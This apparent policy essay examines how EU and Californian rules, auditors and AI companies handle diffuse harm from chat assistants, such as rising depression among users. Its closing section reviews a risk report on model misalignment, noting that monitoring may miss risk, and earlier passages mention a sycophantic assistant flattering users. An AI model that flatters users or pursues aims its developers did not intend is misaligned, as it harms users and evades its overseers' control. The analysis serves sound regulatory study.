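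Researchers also need an outcome they can observe. Medicare's records showed which patients had died, which let researchers discover that Hospital Compare had done little for survival. Judged by its process scores alone, the programme would have looked very successful. An AI provider that tracks its own safety measures has only process scores too, unless it also follows users' health.

Goal-based rules can fail for the same reason. When New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with performance standards, builders tried cheaper materials, and nobody had enough experience to know whether these would keep water out. The materials leaked, and thousands of homes and apartment buildings were later at risk of collapse, according to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020).

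Inspectors also have to judge the quality of a process, which is easiest when they can look for a specific action. A hospital inspector can read a patient's record and see whether the patient received aspirin and had any medical reason not to. Transcripts allow similar checks on an assistant, but the exceptions are harder to recognise. It is usually good to encourage a lonely user to call an old friend, but not if the friend was violent. Even the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI often disagreed. An inspector judging a provider's entire monitoring plan would have even less evidence, because there are no trials showing which plans work.

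## What law, auditors and companies accept at present

The main European and Californian rules on AI assistants require providers to look for diffuse harm and reduce it, but none limits how much of it a provider may cause. Rules of this kind have been tested longest under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has governed the largest social networks, marketplaces and search engines since 2023. Its strictest duties will apply to at least part of ChatGPT by January 2027.

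### Risk duties and audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, a provider must identify, analyse and assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, and again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The Act lists four areas of risk: illegal content; fundamental rights; public debate, elections and public security; and a group that includes public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. A small rise in depression would belong in the last group. The duty covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so a provider can't wait for proof that its product does harm before assessing the risk.

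Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. The Act therefore covers both process and outcomes. Article 34 requires the provider to carry out a diligent assessment, and the word "effective" in Article 35 implies that the measures must reduce the risks. But the Act doesn't say how much harm may remain, so if a provider cut its excess depressive episodes from 50,000 a year to 45,000, a regulator could reasonably call the measure either effective or inadequate.

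Article 37 requires an independent audit every year, which the provider commissions. The auditor has to reach its conclusions with "reasonable assurance", a term from financial auditing that means high but not absolute confidence. Auditors often treat the risk of giving a wrong opinion as a product of three other risks:

$$AR = IR \times CR \times DR$$

Here $IR$ is the chance that a company would break a rule if it had no internal controls, $CR$ is the chance that its controls miss the breach, and $DR$ is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. Suppose an auditor puts $IR$ at 50% and $CR$ at 40%, and will accept a 5% risk of a wrong opinion. Its tests can then miss a breach at most 25% of the time. If the company's controls are weaker and $CR$ is 80%, that limit falls to 12.5% and the auditor has to test more.

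This confidence is about whether the company complied, not how much harm it does. An auditor could be 95% sure that a platform had assessed its effects on mental health without having any idea how large those effects were. The calculation also needs a clear definition of a breach. An auditor can easily count a missing document as a breach, but it's much harder to say when a risk assessment isn't diligent enough.

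### What the auditors did

Nineteen providers published their first audits under the Digital Services Act at the end of 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG had carried out 17 of them. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviews all 19. On systemic risk, the auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its process, linked each risk to some countermeasure and kept its paperwork in line with the Act. Most of their conclusions were "positive" or "positive with comments", and the comments were mostly about procedure too. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but didn't say that any particular feature should have had one.

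That omission would matter for an AI assistant. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to be fairly subtle, so a policy that required an assessment only before a "critical" change might not have covered it.

The auditors' criteria help to explain their caution, because an auditor that measures a company against the company's own reading of the law will seldom find a breach. Holznagel reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY audited Facebook against the wording of the Act, supplemented by Meta's own definitions where Meta had supplied them. The contract stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

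Publishing those definitions still had some value. According to the audit, Facebook counts a complaint decision as timely if it comes within 72 hours, and treats seven violations in a year as "frequent". Outsiders can test Facebook against these figures or argue that they are too lenient, as Holznagel does of the seven-violation threshold. An AI provider could likewise publish what it counts as an acceptable effect on mental health.

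Auditors also avoided judging algorithms. EY's report on YouTube gave no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of its algorithmic systems, and Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte. An auditor who excludes a video site's algorithm can still examine its complaints system and advertising rules, but excluding a chat assistant's model would leave out most of the product, because the model produces nearly everything the user sees.

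The auditors of four platforms (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) declined to give an opinion on systemic risk because the European Commission was already investigating and, they argued, might have evidence they hadn't seen. Auditors shouldn't claim to have enough evidence when they don't, but these auditors could have reported what the platforms' data showed, since the Act entitles them to all the relevant data a platform holds. Holznagel finds no legal basis for declining to give an opinion. The practice also leaves the public without an audit opinion on the services that regulators have most reason to doubt.

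X was the exception. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions despite an open investigation, and was the only auditor in the first round to issue negative ones on systemic risk. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of its data-related risks but didn't provide it. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. FTI objected that X had treated this policy only as a safeguard, when it could also create risk.

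X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round, published in late November 2025, it hired BDO, which withheld such opinions, as the industry group it belongs to had advised auditors to do. The Act allows a company to change auditors, and other EU rules require it from time to time, but Albert understandably sees a danger of "audit capture". Only X and AliExpress changed auditors in that round, so this isn't a trend, but audit firms now know that a critical report can lose them a client.

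Even FTI's findings were about missing or poor analysis. They gave regulators good reason to distrust X's risk assessment but did not include an estimate of how many people X had harmed.

### Risk scores without units

The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, must publish a yearly overview of the most prominent risks and the best ways to reduce them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026), a critique from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, concludes that the Board's first edition mostly summarises what others had already published. That edition follows the Act's list of risks without showing which are most common, and it doesn't evaluate whether the countermeasures it lists work.

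Watolla's criticism that the Board covers only harms that have already happened is less convincing. Watolla cites the Board's statement that it "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", which seems to mean the opposite. If the Board declined to say which harms had occurred, it left out the information a regulator would most need to judge an outcome claim.

Watolla's comparison of the platforms' own assessments is more useful. Most platforms rate each risk for severity and probability, first without their safeguards and then with them. The second rating, called residual risk, is the closest that the DSA's paperwork comes to an outcome claim. But Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X on five, while Google uses no scale. Meta's 2024 ratings for illegal content, on which a higher tier means more risk, were as follows:

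| Risk | Facebook, before and after safeguards | Instagram, before and after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| Hate speech | 4 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 |

Child sexual abuse material and pirated goods have the same rating on Facebook after safeguards. This may be a fair result of Meta's scoring rules, but a regulator can't tell from it how much of either remains. No study could show that tier 3 was the correct rating, because the tiers don't correspond to a number of victims or posts.

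A diffuse harm is especially hard to rate. The hypothetical assistant's excess of 0.05 percentage points might score low because each user's risk barely changes, or high because 50,000 people become ill. TikTok considers the type of harm, who suffers it and how many people in the EU are affected, while Google considers how far a harm reaches and whether it can be remedied. Two providers with identical effects on their users could therefore report different levels of risk, and an auditor who checked only that each had followed its own method would approve both.

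### Enforcement decisions since 2025

The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in December 2025, fining X €120 million for breaching transparency rules. Its second, in May 2026, was the first for a poor risk assessment. The Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to assess properly how often shoppers would come across illegal products (*Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). This was the largest DSA fine up to that point, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*.

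Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. The Commission had an independent organisation buy products from Temu and test them. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had detachable parts that could choke a child. The breach was in Temu's process, but the Commission proved it with evidence about the products. A Temu spokesperson said the company disagreed with the decision (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*).

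The case shows that a duty to assess risk can be effective when a regulator can check the assessment against real-world evidence. The closest equivalent for an AI assistant would be for the regulator to run thousands of test conversations and count the bad replies. This could reveal that a provider had underestimated how often its assistant flatters people, but not that it had underestimated how many of them become depressed.

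Temu then had to submit a plan to remedy the breach. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), the Commission accepted the plan in October. Temu has to use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its steps reduce the risk, and deliver an interim assessment within four months. Unlike a pure deferral, this arrangement has a deadline, although "reliable metrics" doesn't commit Temu to any particular result. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* reports a separate preliminary finding that Temu's measures against illegal products were inadequate.

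The European Commission's cases against social media companies involve something closer to diffuse harm. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) objects to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had ignored important signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok's tools for limiting screen time did not seem to work, because users could easily dismiss them. The Commission suggested changes to the basic design, such as switching off endless scrolling after a while.

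To reach these views, the Commission examined TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, reviewed research and interviewed experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction. Its announcement doesn't estimate how many people TikTok has made ill. In effect, the Commission is relying on leading indicators and a plausible account of how the harm happens, and expects the company to investigate further. This approach lets it act without waiting years for a measurement, but TikTok could make every suggested change without anyone knowing whether its users were better off.

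NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) reports a similar preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook in July. In November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* also said that TikTok's recommendations can trap vulnerable people in a stream of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. These findings are not final, so it is not yet clear whether this kind of evidence will be enough for a fine.

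### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has four months from notification to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing effects on users' mental well-being (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

It's unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that many conversations don't involve search. Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and they see a case for including the chat function. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, so a narrower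 reading is possible. Under that reading, OpenAI would have to assess how ChatGPT selects and cites sources, but perhaps not how it talks to lonely users.

The designation also gives approved researchers a right to request data for studies of systemic risk. With enough access, they could estimate for themselves how often conversations go wrong, the $r$ in the earlier formula. Estimating $d$, the excess chance of harm from each such conversation, would be harder, because researchers can request data from a randomised trial only if OpenAI has run one, and they can't use the right of access to assign users to a different version themselves.

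### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act regulates the models behind such services. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can enforce the Act's duties on model developers with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

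Appendix 1 of the Code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. This could include a campaign to mislead voters, but it doesn't cover an assistant that makes its users slightly more dependent, because that effect isn't strategic. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public mental health. A developer could therefore include depression if it first decided that the risk was systemic.

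For each risk it identifies, the developer has to estimate the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4). The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros or a word such as "moderate". After release, the developer must keep gathering evidence (Measure 3.5), for instance from user feedback, incident reports, outside evaluators or privacy-preserving analysis of usage logs. It then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and signatories commit to go ahead with a model only if it is.

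Under Measure 4.1, developers normally make that decision by defining measurable tiers based on what the model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a weapon. If tiers don't suit a risk, they can use other criteria, but only for risks outside the specified four. This exception makes sense for depression, because an assistant can flatter people or keep them up at night without any rare ability. But it also gives developers the most freedom with the harms that are hardest to measure. One developer might accept a model if a randomised trial rules out a rise in depression of more than 0.06 percentage points, while another might rely on the judgement of an internal committee.

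Like the DSA, the Code mixes the two kinds of argument, but it comes closer to requiring an outcome claim because the developer must estimate the harm and state that it is acceptable. For mental health, though, the supporting evidence could be just a qualitative estimate and a description of the developer's monitoring.

### Company frameworks

The largest AI companies have their own policies on when a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 set risk thresholds for persuasion as well as for cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o's written persuasion scored just inside the "medium" band.

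In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. The revised framework covered only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse of its products.

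Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. But OpenAI had a reasonable case on covert propaganda. The damage a persuasive model does depends a lot on who uses it and how many people they reach, and investigators can see that better by examining a campaign's accounts than by running a laboratory test.

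The case is weaker for diffuse harm. Misuse investigations look for people with bad intentions, and there may be no such person when an assistant slowly makes a lonely user more dependent. The criteria also exclude diffuse harm almost by definition, because it builds up gradually, is hard to measure and can often be remedied. OpenAI's promises after the sycophantic GPT-4o update were about process and its later prevalence figures are proxy measures, so neither sets a limit on harm to users.

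In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Models that reach it require stronger safeguards under the framework. But the threshold concerns a model's capabilities, and an assistant could make millions of people a little more dependent without coming near it.

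Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 covers misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. All three concern catastrophes. Anthropic publishes its research on sycophancy and the weakening of users' judgement separately, as studies of how often these problems occur. It could report a worrying rate in these studies without having to argue that the rate was acceptable.

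### California's companion-chatbot law

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to a crisis service. They must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Very few teenagers use ChatGPT for three hours at a stretch, so if users of companion apps are similar, most minors would never see the reminder.

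From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many times they referred users to crisis services. This is a process requirement, because both the protocols and the referral count describe what the operator does.

Suppose an operator reports 10,000 referrals one year and 15,000 the next. The chatbot may have driven more people into crisis, but the same increase would result if the number of users grew by half, or if the operator improved its detection from 40% of people in crisis to 60%. The count alone can therefore make an operator with poor detection look safer than one with good detection. It would be much more informative if operators also had to report how many users they have and what share of known cases their system detects.

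The law also lets people injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That could give operators a strong incentive to prevent traceable harm. But a person who had one of the 50,000 excess episodes could not show that the chatbot had caused it, and an operator that had followed its protocols might not have broken the law.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

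The most thorough recent outside review of a company's safety argument was about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, not diffuse harm. But the reviewers had to judge the same combination of claims about outcomes and evidence about processes.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. Several are about outcomes, for example that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". Others are about how likely Anthropic's safeguards are to prevent a catastrophe, and a long appendix describes how the company monitors its own use of its models. One claim is that the company has thought of enough ways things could go wrong. Anthropic expresses its conclusions in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so these ratings, too, are hard to check because they have no units.

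Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

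This was a more substantive judgement than most DSA auditors have been willing to make, and METR made it with fewer formal powers. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change any of their conclusions in response to its comments. Under terms Anthropic announced five days before the review came out, it can no longer veto METR's reports, though it can still require narrow redactions.

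The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could therefore have accepted its conclusion for the wrong reason. The reviewers' own reason for accepting it will become less reliable as models improve, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.
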